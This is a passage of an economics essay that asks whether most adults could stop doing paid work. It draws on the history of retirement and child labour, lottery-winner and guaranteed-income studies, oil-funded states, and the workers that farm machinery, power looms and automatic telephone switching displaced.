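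Retirement also became less responsive to income over time. Costa puts the elasticity at 0.25 to 0.42 in 1940 and 1950 and at about zero in recent decades. A 1977 law provided one of the clearest recent tests by cutting Social Security benefits for people born after 1916, by 13% for a typical worker retiring at 65. Krueger and Pischke, whose work Costa cites, found no significant effect on retirement. Costa concludes that rising income may explain none of the decline in paid work among older men between 1950 and 1980.

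One possible reason is that most men now reach old age with enough to live on, so extra income has less effect on whether they retire. *Pensions and Retirement Among Black Union Army Veterans* (Costa, 2010) offers some support for this, finding that Black veterans, who were much poorer than white veterans, responded more than twice as strongly to pensions. Retirement also became more attractive. In 1880 nearly half of retired men lived with children or other relatives, and old people were advised to lead a quiet life. By the 1950s, companies and insurers were advertising retirement as a time for travel and golf, and television had made entertainment cheap. Once most men of 65 had stopped working, others may have stopped because it was normal.

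### The partial reversal

The decline ended in the mid-1980s, and older men have been working more since the early 1990s. The Center for Retirement Research defines the average retirement age as the age at which participation drops below 50%. For men it was 64.6 in 2024, three years higher than in 1994 and almost back to its level in the 1960s. For women it was 62.6, but this is harder to interpret because each generation of women had spent more of its life in paid work than the one before.

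In 2024, participation among men well past 65 was close to its 1964 level, which suggests that around a quarter of men over 65 are now in the labour force. Participation among men between 50 and 65 was still far below its 1964 level.

Several changes encouraged older people to keep working. Congress raised the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67, stopped reducing benefits for people who kept earning after that age, and increased benefits for those who claimed late. By one estimate, these reforms explain about a fifth of the rise in work at ages 65 to 69. Employers replaced pensions that encouraged people to leave at a set age with savings accounts that did not, and fewer offered health insurance to retirees. Older workers were also better educated than before, and their jobs were less physically demanding.

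Older men are therefore an imperfect precedent for a permanent fall. On the current definition, their participation dropped below one in five around 1980, stayed there for at least two decades, and then apparently rose above it again, even though the country was growing richer. The Center expects little further increase, because most of these changes are complete, and it does not expect the retirement age to fall.

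### The end of child labour

Child labour fell faster. Robert Whaples, in the EH.Net encyclopedia, gives these American rates:

| Share of US children aged 10 to 15 in the labour force | 1880 | 1900 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 32.5% | 26.1% | 6.4% |
| Girls | 12.2% | 6.4% | 2.9% |

In Britain, the share of boys aged 10 to 14 who worked fell from 37% to 18% between 1851 and 1911, and the share of girls fell from 20% to 10%, according to HumanProgress. The early figures are probably too low. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) matched the employment records of children at two cotton mills to the 1851 census and found that the census had failed to record a third of them as workers. Their parents had usually listed them as "scholar", which was partly true, since the law required these children to spend part of each working day at school. If the census missed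 the same share of working children in other trades, about 22% of all children aged 8 to 12 had jobs, not the 15% it recorded.

Historians disagree about whether law, schooling, family income or machinery ended child labour. In the United States, the evidence that law ended it is weak. The Supreme Court struck down two early federal laws, and the first lasting national ban came in 1938, when few children still worked. Many states had passed their own laws earlier, and employment of 13-year-olds fell where the minimum age became 14. But Moehling, whose study Whaples cites, found that it also fell among 13-year-olds whom such laws did not cover. She attributes at most a small part of the decline to state laws. States may have passed them because child labour was already disappearing.

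Most state age limits in 1900 applied to manufacturing, but about two-thirds of working boys were on farms. The share of all boys aged 10 to 15 who worked in farming, calculated from Whaples's figures, fell from about 18% in 1900 to 5% in 1930, a drop of 73%. The share who worked outside farming fell from 8.5% to 1.6%, a drop of 81%. Factory laws and factory machinery could explain why the drop was larger outside farming, but they could hardly explain the decline on farms.

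In Britain the law may have mattered more, though not at first. Parliament appointed factory inspectors in 1833, and in their returns the share of mill workers under 13 fell from 13.4% in 1835 to 4.7% in 1838. By 1869 the share was back at 10.4%. You and Tertzakian conclude that neither the early Factory Acts nor new technology reduced children's factory work quickly or effectively. Carolyn Tuttle, also writing for EH.Net, says that fines were low and enforcement was lax.

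Tuttle also dismisses compulsory schooling, on the ground that it came only in the 1870s. Her own figures suggest otherwise:

| British workers under 15 | 1851 | 1861 | 1871 | 1881 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles and dyeing | 241,500 | 196,400 | 198,300 | 141,500 |
| Mining | 38,700 | 45,600 | 44,000 | 30,900 |

The numbers barely changed in the 1860s, then fell by almost 30% in both industries in the 1870s, just as schooling became compulsory. The timing is consistent with school laws being a cause, but does not prove it. *New estimates on child labour and education in England and Wales (1870-1914)* argues that education policy was instrumental in ending child labour, even though the state's efforts were patchy and reluctant.

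Rising family income could explain the decline in child labor in both countries, on farms as well as in factories. It also explains why parents could obey laws requiring school attendance. In American families with working children, the children earned 23% of household income in 1917–19, which a poor family could not easily give up. Early textile machinery created jobs that children could do, and later machinery removed some of them.

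### What the two groups had in common

Children who left paid work lived on their parents' wages, and older men lived on savings, support from grown-up children and eventually pensions, which younger workers largely financed through taxes. Society didn't need a new source of income because most adults of working age still had jobs. If paid work shrank to a small minority of adults, far fewer earners would be left to support everyone else, so most of the money would have to come from another source, such as the profits of automated firms.

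Not working also became respectable for both groups, and for children it became compulsory. People thought that a boy of 12 belonged in school and that a man of 70 had earned his rest, but they still expected a healthy man of 40 to have a job. The law also made the change harder to undo for children, since a 12-year-old cannot legally take a full-time factory job when wages rise, while a man of 70 can go back to work when pension rules change.

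### How far ageing could lower the total

Even if the population aged much more than in the earlier example, far more than one in five adults would still work. Suppose half of all adults were over 65, a far larger share than in Japan today, and that 20% of them and 75% of younger adults worked. The overall employment rate would be 47.5% (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 75%). If nobody over 65 worked and 75% of younger adults still did, the rate would fall to 20% only when 73% of adults were over 65.

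Earlier retirement would have a larger effect. If everyone lived to 83, with equal numbers of people at each age from 18 up, and 80% of people worked from 22 until they retired, then retirement at 65 would mean that about 53% of adults had jobs. For that share to fall to 20%, people would have to retire at 38. In 1880 most American men were still working at 70. By the time retirement ages stopped falling a century later, the average was in the early sixties.

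## What people do when income arrives without work

If most working-age adults left paid work, as children and older men have, they would need an income that did not come from anyone's job. Economists have measured how people respond to such an income, mainly by following lottery winners and running trials that hand out cash. People work less, but on this evidence most would stop only if the income were very large.

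### Lottery winners

Lottery prizes, like the Union Army pensions, show the income effect on its own. But people who buy more tickets win more, and they may also differ from others in how keen they are to work.

In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues sorted Swedish lottery players into groups within which only luck decided the size of the prize. One group consists of 1,509 savers who each won a single fixed prize in December 1990 from a bank account that paid prizes instead of interest. In another lottery, the researchers matched each big winner with up to 100 players of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets. They followed about 200,000 players aged 21 to 64 through government registers for up to ten years.

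Swedish lottery winners cut back on work almost at once, but only modestly. For every 100 kronor won, their pre-tax earnings fell by about 1.1 kronor a year and stayed lower for at least ten years. A prize of 1 million kronor ($140,000), nearly six times the median Swede's yearly disposable income, lowered earnings by 5.5%. It also reduced the share of winners with work, defined as earning more than about $3,500 a year, by 2 percentage points. Quitting accounted for roughly 40% of the lost earnings in the first five years and about a quarter by the tenth. Most of the rest came from shorter hours.

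Americans respond more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used tax records to study 90,731 people of working age who won at least $30,000 in a state lottery. It compared them with people who won in later years, whose earnings had followed the same path until the first group won.

| | Swedish winners | US winners |
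|---|---|---|
| Fall in winner's yearly earnings per 100 won | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Fall in employment per $100,000 won | about 1.4 points | 3.7 points |
| Part of the winner's lost earnings due to quitting | about 40% | about half |

A lump sum is hard to compare with a wage, so Golosov and colleagues convert each prize into a yearly income. They assume the winner lives to 80, earns 2.5% interest and spends the prize evenly over the remaining years. A $100,000 prize won at 44, the average age in their sample, is then worth about $4,100 a year. By this measure, each extra dollar of yearly unearned income lowers a household's earnings from work by 52 cents. Its taxes on those earnings fall by 11 cents, and its spending rises by 58 cents. For the Swedish results, the same conversion gives a fall in earnings of about 30 öre per krona when spouses are included.

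The assumption that lottery winners spend their prizes evenly over time looks reasonable. Golosov and colleagues used tax data to calculate how much of the prize money winners used each year, and got nearly the same figure as under that assumption. In Sweden, people who won monthly instalments changed their earnings in much the same way as those who won lump sums.

Low earners were the most likely to quit. Among the poorest quarter of American lottery winners, winning $100,000 reduced employment by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points among the richest quarter. The richest quarter still gave up more pay for each dollar of yearly income from the prize, 67 cents compared with 31 cents for the poorest, because they had more pay to give up and could cut their earnings without leaving work. If everyone received the same payment, the people who left their jobs would probably be mostly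 low-paid, and employment would fall by more than output.

### The price of stopping work

Before they won, 79% of the American winners had jobs. If employment falls by 3.7 percentage points per $100,000 won, reducing it to 20% would take an after-tax prize of about $1.6 million each. For a 44-year-old, this is equivalent to $65,000 a year for life, almost twice the $34,500 that winners had been earning on average (counting people without jobs as zero). The Swedish estimate implies a prize of more than $3 million.

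Even these sums are probably too low, because they assume that every dollar won has the same effect. Golosov and colleagues found that winners of $30,000 to $300,000 reduced their yearly earnings by more than $5.50 for each $100 won, while those who won more than $1 million reduced theirs by less than $1. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since earnings can't fall below zero. But at $1 per $100, a $2 million prize would cut earnings by $20,000 a year, well short of what the average winner made. Many people who could afford to stop evidently keep working. The evidence on very large prizes is thin, however, because only about one winner in ten gained more than $200,000 after tax.

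The same arithmetic can estimate the effect of a basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. Proposals for the United States often set it at $1,000 a month. Paid for life from age 44, that is worth as much as a prize of about $295,000. It would lower employment by about 11 percentage points at the American rate and 4 at the Swedish one. An 11-point fall would be the largest in modern American history outside a crisis, but would still leave more than two-thirds of the people in this sample at work.

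### Trials of a guaranteed income

Trials test unconditional payments directly, though only for a few years. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on one of the largest, the OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study, which enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes in Illinois and Texas. From November 2020, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month for three years, while the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%.

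The payments reduced employment by 3.9 percentage points and the average working week by one to two hours. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. For each dollar received, the household's other income fell by 29 cents, including 16 cents of the recipient's own income.

The employment figure is less certain than the others. Surveys show a fall of 2.2 points, and employers' reports to the state show a fall of 6.6. The researchers prefer the 3.9-point estimate because it combines the two, but its margin of error still allows for a fall of anywhere from about half a point to seven points.

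Most of the lost hours came from people having no job, whereas in Sweden most came from employed people working less. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that low-paid jobs seldom let people choose their hours, and 44% of the participants who had jobs at the start said they would have preferred a different number of hours. Their position was like that of the woman in the earlier example, who had to choose between 40 hours a week and none. The payments also let people wait longer between jobs, 8.6 months on average instead of 7.8. The longer wait did not lead to better jobs, and people spent more of their extra time on leisure than on anything else.

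A trial in Germany seems at first to contradict this. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years with 1,580 who did not. The payments raised recipients' incomes by 46% to 110%. All participants were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and were not unemployed when the trial began. Private donors funded the trial, around 140,000 of them according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*.

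Bernhard and colleagues found no effect on employment, but their sample of 107 recipients was too small to support their conclusion that income does not affect whether people work. They can rule out a fall of more than 5 percentage points, but not a fall of 3.9 points like the one in the American trial. Reported hours fell by 1.3 a week, close to the American result. About 3% of recipients moved to part-time work, a shift too small to distinguish from chance, and about another 3% enrolled in training or education.

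### Reading the smaller trials

American cities, charities and researchers have run dozens of smaller trials, and people who have reviewed them disagree about the results. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments, draws on more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. It reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of programmes.

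Corinth and Mayhew (2026) are less optimistic in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a review for the American Enterprise Institute. Of 122 pilots since 2017, 30 assigned payments at random and reported employment. The average effect on employment in those 30 was a rise of 0.8 percentage points, but the results ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20. Half of the pilots had 151 recipients or fewer, and on average more than a third of participants dropped out before the end. In the four pilots with at least 500 recipients, the average effect was a fall of 3.2 points.

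The large trials deserve more weight. A tally of programmes counts a pilot with 100 recipients the same as the one in Los Angeles with 3,202, and small pilots produce big rises and falls by chance. The memo also uses pilots without a random comparison group, and many of these ran while the economy was recovering from the pandemic, when full-time work would have risen anyway. The Los Angeles results are weaker because more than half of the participants dropped out. The OpenResearch trial is the most reliable of the four, because 96% of its participants answered the final survey and the researchers could check their answers against official records.

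### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid every resident a permanent dividend since 1982 from a state fund built on oil revenue. Peck (2023), in *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?*, puts the dividend at around $2,000 a year per person, or $3,900 for the average household.

*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began. The study found no effect on employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%.

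Jones and Marinescu argue that Alaska's dividend creates enough jobs to make up for the people who work less, because residents spend some of it at local businesses, which then need more staff. They point out that employment did better in trades that sell to local customers than in those that sell to the rest of the world, which fits this explanation. Alaska's oil money, however, comes largely from outside the local economy. If a government taxed its own residents to pay for a dividend, much of the extra spending by some households would be offset by lower spending in others.

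Other researchers have found that the dividend discourages work slightly. Feinberg and Kuehn, as summarized by Corinth and Mayhew, found that a 10% rise in income was associated with a fall in labour supply of up to 1.5% for men and 1.8% for married women. The two results are not far apart, since $2,000 a year would lower employment by less than 2 percentage points at the American lottery rate, and a comparison based on a single state could easily miss a change that small. Payments from casino profits to members of the Eastern Cherokee, which are also permanent, had no measurable effect on whether parents worked.

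### From a trial to a whole country

Few people would give up a good job for three years of $1,000 a month, because they would need another job when the money ended. A permanent payment should therefore reduce employment more, and the OpenResearch results offer some support for this. The gap in employment between recipients and the comparison group widened over the trial, then seemed to narrow near the end, when recipients were looking harder for work. But recipients spent nearly all of the money as it came instead of saving it for later, and the best estimate is that they finished about $1,000 further in debt than the comparison group. People who live from month to month may react to a temporary income much as they would to a permanent one, at least until the payments are close to ending.

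Lottery prizes avoid the problem that trial payments end, but both winners and trial participants live among people who still have jobs. A recipient who quits may lose touch with colleagues, find her friends busy all day and have to explain to relatives what she does. If half the town had quit too, staying at home would be easier and perhaps more enjoyable. The history of retirement suggests that other people's choices matter, since older men kept leaving work after their response to extra income had weakened. Corinth and Mayhew also expect a permanent, universal payment to change attitudes to work, which no trial with a thousand recipients scattered over two states can measure.

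The 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas who work a little less are too few to affect wages. If millions of people did the same, employers would have to offer more to fill jobs, and the higher pay would bring back some of those who had left, provided that employers still needed people.

A national scheme that paid $1,000 a month to each of the 275.7 million American adults in the official jobs figures would cost $3.3 trillion a year. If the government raised that from taxes on earnings, an hour of work would pay less, which would add a substitution effect to the income effect. None of the trials include this tax effect, because donors or existing public budgets funded them. The lottery-based figures of 4 to 11 points may therefore be too low for a universal payment of this size. But the actual fall in employment would have to be several times larger than those figures to bring employment near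 one in five adults.

### Oil states that pay through jobs

Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia have given their citizens a share of a very large unearned income for decades. They provide cheap fuel and free medical care and don't tax wages, but much of the money has reached families as salaries for government jobs. Under Kuwait's constitution, work is a duty of every citizen and the state must make it available. Around four in five Kuwaitis with jobs work for the government, usually for better pay and shorter hours than private firms offer.

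Foreigners do most of the other work. They make up roughly 70% of Kuwait's population, close to 90% of Qatar's and more than 40% of Saudi Arabia's. Most are there on work permits and have to leave if they lose their jobs, so nearly all the foreign adults work. As a result, Qatar has one of the highest employment rates in the world, even though its citizens are among the world's richest people and hold only about one job in twenty.

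Roughly half of adult citizens have jobs in each of the three countries. In Saudi Arabia's official labour survey, the figure was about 48% in early 2025. This is lower than in most rich countries, but women account for much of the gap, and oil money is only one reason fewer of them work. Although the country still relied on oil, the share of Saudi women in the labour force roughly doubled between 2017 and 2023, to about 35%, after the government loosened its restrictions on them and pressed private firms to hire citizens.

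Citizens of the Gulf states had to take a job to collect much of their share of the oil revenue, so their behaviour does not show what people would do with a large unconditional income. A clerk in an overstaffed ministry counts as employed even if the ministry would run just as well without him. His salary is partly a wage and partly a share of the oil revenue, and he would lose both by quitting. The Gulf does show that a government with plenty of money and little need for its citizens' labour may still prefer to employ them. A government whose economy ran on machines instead of migrants could make the same choice, and the employment rate would then be a poor measure of how much human work the economy needed.

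### Nauru during and after the boom

Nauru, a Pacific island with about 7,000 people at the time, took over its phosphate mines in 1970 and within a few years had one of the highest incomes per head in the world. The government charged no income tax, provided free schooling and medical care, and passed on royalties to landowners. Contract workers from China and from what are now Kiribati and Tuvalu did most of the mining. Most Nauruans with jobs worked for the government. The figures from those years are too sparse to show how many citizens gave up work because they could afford to.

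By the end of the twentieth century, most of Nauru's phosphate was gone and the country had lost most of its savings to bad investments. The government could no longer pay its staff reliably. By one often-quoted estimate, unemployment was 90% in 2004. That figure is too rough to treat as a measurement, but it leaves little doubt that paid work had become scarce. Nauruans fell back on fishing, relatives and foreign aid. Jobs returned later, largely because Australia paid Nauru to hold asylum seekers and foreign fleets paid to fish in its waters.

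Paid work on Nauru fell most clearly when the phosphate income that had funded the jobs ran out, and the boom had left few other employers. Nauru's experience is closer to that of Yemen or Djibouti than to that of a society rich enough to stop working.

### Low pay without a safety net

Poor countries have some of the highest employment rates in the world despite very low wages, so low pay does not seem to draw people out of work as unearned income might. In *How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2018) compared surveys from countries at all levels of income and found that adults in poor countries work about 50% more hours a week than adults in rich ones. Their count includes unpaid work on family farms and in family businesses, but not housework. The pattern holds for men and women and for people with different amounts of schooling. It is especially strong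 among older people, few of whom have pensions in poor countries.

A small change to the earlier example explains why. Suppose the woman with 80 hours a week to divide needs at least *S* dollars a week for food and shelter, and only spending above that level gives her any satisfaction. She now maximizes (spending − *S*) × free hours, and the hours she works become

hours = 40 + (*S* − *N*) / (2*w*)

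where *w* is her hourly wage and *N* her other weekly income, as before. The answer depends on whether *N* covers *S*. With necessities of $100 a week:

| Hourly wage | Hours with no other income | Hours with $400 a week of other income |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 42.5 | 32.5 |
| $5 | 50 | 10 |
| $2 | 65 | 0 |

Without other income, she works longer as her wage falls, because she needs more hours to buy the same food. With $400 a week of other income, she works less as her wage falls, and stops when it reaches $3.75 an hour. A wage low enough to make her work 65 hours without the $400 would let her stay at home with it. If her wage fell below $1.25 an hour and she had no other income, even 80 hours of work would not buy what she needs, and she would have to depend on someone else or go hungry.

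Whether machines would push wages down that far is a separate question about the demand for labour, but low wages alone would not empty the workforce. People with no other income would take whatever work was left, however badly it paid. If there was none, they would work for themselves by farming, fishing or trading, as most people in the poorest countries do now. Most adults would leave paid work by choice and stay out only if they had a reliable income from property, the state or relatives who still earn.

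The lottery results suggest that $65,000 a year, in the 2016 prices Golosov and colleagues use, might persuade four in five adults not to work. The United States produced about $74,000 worth of goods and services per adult that year. Paying every adult $65,000 would have taken nearly nine-tenths of that output, and most of the people who produced it would have stopped working. Smaller payments could be enough if wages fell or if not working became normal. Otherwise, an economy could afford to let most adults stop working only if it were several times richer than the United States was in 2016 and could keep producing that wealth with few workers.

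## How workers displaced by machines found other work

Paid work can also shrink because employers no longer need people. Machines have taken over most of the farm and factory tasks that Americans did in 1870, yet a larger share of adults does paid work now than then. Displaced workers, or more often their children, found other jobs.

A hypothetical village of 100 workers shows how displaced workers usually find other work. Forty of them grow food and 60 make everything else. Each earns and spends $100 a week. A new machine lets each farm worker grow twice as much, and competition halves the price of food. People eat slightly better and buy 10% more, so the village's weekly food bill falls from $4,000 to $2,200, and 22 farm workers can grow all of it. The other 18 lose their jobs. But customers now have $1,800 a week left over, and if they spend it on boots, schooling and haircuts, that is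 enough to employ 18 people at the same wage.

Each step can fail. If the machine's owner has no competitors, the price of food may not fall. The savings then become profits, which create jobs only when someone spends them. In a recession, customers may hold on to the $1,800. The example also leaves out the cost of the machine and the time a farmhand needs to learn to make boots, and it works only if the extra boots need human bootmakers.

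New machines and higher incomes also create tasks that nobody did before. Tractors need mechanics, and people who spend less on food may use the savings to pay for driving lessons.

### Displacement and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, divide these forces into three effects on the demand for labour, which they measure as the total pay of all workers per head of population. The *productivity effect* is the extra demand for labour that comes from cheaper production and higher output. The *displacement effect* is the loss of tasks to machines, which lowers labour's share of income. The *new-task effect*, which they call reinstatement, raises that share when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. Apart from some smaller adjustments,

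growth in total pay ≈ productivity effect − displacement effect + new-task effect

Automation raises output, which tends to raise workers' pay, but it also takes tasks from them, and the loss can easily exceed the gain. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, each of which always takes 1% of spending. People do 60 of them and receive 60% of income. If machines take over six of those tasks, labour's share falls to 54%, and output has to rise by 11% (60/54) for workers' total pay to buy as much as before. If the machines do the six tasks for a quarter less than people did, output rises by only about 1.7%, and total pay falls by about 8%. For workers to break even, the machines would have to be nearly six times cheaper than the people they replaced. Machines that are only slightly cheaper than people can therefore reduce workers' pay more than much cheaper machines would.

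Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for the United States show what changed after 1987:

| Average effect on total pay per head, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.5% |
| Displacement | −0.5% | −0.7% |
| New tasks | +0.5% | +0.35% |
| Growth in total pay, including smaller effects | +2.5% | +1.3% |

In the first period, people gained new tasks as fast as they lost old ones. In the second, they lost tasks faster and gained new ones more slowly, which took about 10% off total pay over 30 years. But slower productivity growth accounted for roughly three-quarters of the slowdown in total pay growth.

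These estimates are indirect because no statistical office counts tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo derive the estimates from labour's share of income in each industry, after allowing for changes in wages and in the cost of capital. They attribute any unexplained fall in that share to displacement and any unexplained rise to new tasks. Weaker unions or more powerful employers could also lower labour's share, and the method would count that as displacement.

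The estimates also measure pay rather than the number of people at work. Between 1987 and 2017, the share of American adults with a job fell only from 61.5% to 60.1%, even though displacement outpaced the creation of new tasks.

### Leaving the farm

Farming is the largest case of displacement on record. These are approximate shares of all workers, from estimates based mainly on censuses:

| Share of workers in farming | Britain | United States |
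|---|---|---|
| About 1800 | 36% | 74% |
| About 1850 | 22% | 55–60% |
| About 1900 | 9% | 40% |
| About 1950 | 5% | 12% |
| About 2000 | 2% | 2% |

Britain's share fell by just under 3 percentage points a decade in the nineteenth century. The American share fell by a little over 3 points a decade in the same period, then by between 5 and 6 points a decade from 1900 to 1950.

In 1830, growing 100 bushels of wheat in the United States took 250 to 300 hours of work with a walking plough, a sickle and a flail. Horse-drawn machinery cut this to 40 to 50 hours by 1890, and tractors and combine harvesters cut it to 15 to 20 hours by 1930. People did not eat enough extra bread to keep the same number of farmers busy. The average American family spent more than 40% of its budget on food in 1901 and about 13% a century later, which left far more money for other things, as in the village.

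Britain is a less clear case because imported food replaced the work of many of its farm workers. After Parliament dropped its tariffs on grain in the 1840s, farmers in Russia and North America grew much of the grain for Britain's bread, and British workers made cloth, ships and machinery to pay for it. The United States exported food throughout, so machines and better methods explain more of the decline in farm work there.

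American census figures show which jobs replaced farm work. Between 1900 and 1950, farmers and farm labourers fell from 38% to 12% of workers, while clerical workers rose from 3% to 12%, factory operatives and drivers from 13% to 20%, and professionals from 4% to 9%. Some other kinds of work also shrank, including domestic service and unskilled labour outside farming, so the growing occupations absorbed more than the people leaving farms.

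Much of this change could happen without anyone switching jobs in mid-career. The number of Americans working on farms peaked at nearly 12 million around 1910 and was about 7 million in 1950, a fall of roughly 12% a decade. If people work for about 45 years, more than a fifth of an occupation retires or dies each decade, so farming could have shrunk this fast just because fewer farm children took it up. By 1970 the number had halved to 3.5 million. This fall, about 30% a decade, was too fast to be explained by retirements and deaths alone, and many farmers and farmhands had to find other work as adults. Some, especially in the rural South, never found steady work again.

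Two of every three American jobs would have to disappear, with nothing replacing them, before only one adult in five had a job. If machines removed between 5 and 6% of all jobs each decade, as they did on farms from 1900 to 1950, that would take about 120 years.

### Why cotton mills hired before they fired

Rapid productivity growth alone does not explain why farming lost workers. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, cites estimates that output per hour in American wheat farming grew by 2.6% a year from the mid-1800s to the early 1900s. In cotton mills it grew faster, at 3% a year from 1820 to 1900, yet the mills kept hiring. Steel and car makers also added workers for decades while machines reduced the labour needed for each ton of steel and each car.

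Bessen's explanation rests on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If competition passes on the whole cost saving to buyers, then for small changes

change in employment = (elasticity − 1) × change in output per worker

With an elasticity of 2, a 1% gain in output per worker raises sales by 2% and employment by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same gain cuts employment by 0.5%.

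The elasticity of demand falls as a product gets cheaper, because people meet their most pressing needs first. Suppose a town's uses for cloth range evenly in value from $10 a yard, for a first shirt, down to almost nothing, for a dusting rag. People buy cloth for every use worth more than the price, and each $1 cut in the price adds 1,000 yards to weekly sales. A weaver earns $100 a week, and wages are the only cost.

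| Yards per weaver per week | Price per yard | Elasticity | Yards sold per week | Weavers employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | $8 | 4 | 2,000 | 160 |
| 20 | $5 | 1 | 5,000 | 250 |
| 50 | $2 | 0.25 | 8,000 | 160 |
| 100 | $1 | 0.11 | 9,000 | 90 |

As looms become more productive, they first create 90 jobs and then destroy 160, though nothing else about them changes. Bessen shows that demand produces this pattern under many common assumptions about how people value a product's uses.

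American cotton fits the pattern. In the early nineteenth century, the average adult owned one set of clothes, according to VoxEU's *Automation and Jobs*, a summary of Bessen's research. Output per hour rose nearly 30-fold over the century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the labor needed to make it must have more than tripled. Between 1810 and 2011, output per hour rose more than 800-fold, which implies roughly another 27-fold increase after 1900. By then, most people already had plenty of clothes. The industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports caused some of the losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

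Rising incomes also helped people buy more cloth, but income per head grew only 30-fold over those two centuries, far less than the price of cloth fell. The timing favours Bessen's account too. Cotton consumption took off after the power loom reached the United States in 1814, and steel consumption took off after the country adopted in 1856 the Bessemer process, a cheaper way of making steel.

An industry may therefore gain workers as machines improve if the price of its product has hardly begun to fall. In a second study, *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019), he concluded that new technologies might shrink some industries and expand others without causing mass unemployment, although workers might have to learn new occupations. Both studies assume that each unit of output still needs some human labour. If looms ran with nobody tending them, the town could buy any amount of cloth without employing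 any weavers, but Bessen considered such complete replacement rare.

### The telephone operators

Telephone operators lost nearly their whole occupation to a machine. In the early twentieth century, they connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, was the country's largest employer in the early 1920s, and about half its staff were operators. Operators were nearly all young, white, American-born women, and about 4% of the working women in that group did the job in 1920. Many stayed only briefly, so perhaps one in seven of those born around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

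From the late 1910s, AT&T replaced operators on local calls with rotary dials and mechanical switches, one city at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used these differences in timing, which they established from company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They compared census records from 1910 to 1940 for 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. The number of young operators in a city fell by 50% to 80% as soon as it switched.

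Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators to the next census, using family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online to follow women whose names changed when they married. They compared the operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators than those in other cities, and about 4 points less likely to have any job. Among women who had been over 25 at the start, the drop in employment was about 7 points. Those who still worked were 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

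These losses are moderate for workers whose job almost disappeared, partly because many young women at the time left work within ten years anyway. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company after a year and 33 had jobs elsewhere, in shops, offices and restaurants, but many had spent time unemployed and earned less than before.

Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. In cities that switched, the share of young white American-born women working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job rose by 0.03 points, or practically nothing. Among those who worked, the loss of operators' jobs almost exactly matched growth in other occupations:

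| Change in share of working women aged 16 to 25 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 |

Women in their early twenties more often became secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, while teenagers more often took restaurant jobs, which paid less.

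The estimate of zero effect on employment has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so it doesn't rule out a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs. The shift into particular occupations is better evidence that young women found other work, because typing and restaurant jobs grew far more than if the women who would have become operators had spread out across existing jobs.

Feigenbaum and Gross think this recovery came from employers finding new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor who couldn't compete with AT&T for staff before, for example, might now hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Cheaper telephone calls can't explain the recovery. AT&T usually raised its prices when it brought in dialling, and the new system saved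 a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no fall in young women's wages, though their data could have missed a change of up to 10%.

This did not happen everywhere. In cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the switch to dialling. The recovery also appears to have been weaker in cities that relied on manufacturing, which mostly employed men. Whether displaced workers find new work seems to depend on customers having money to spend and on growing industries being willing to hire them. Operators were also a small part of the workforce, and the switch eliminated about 2% of young women's jobs in each city.

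### Jobs with new names

Nationally, new kinds of work have been a large source of employment. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, estimate that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its lists since 1940. Reports sometimes overstate this result by referring to "occupations that did not exist in 1940".

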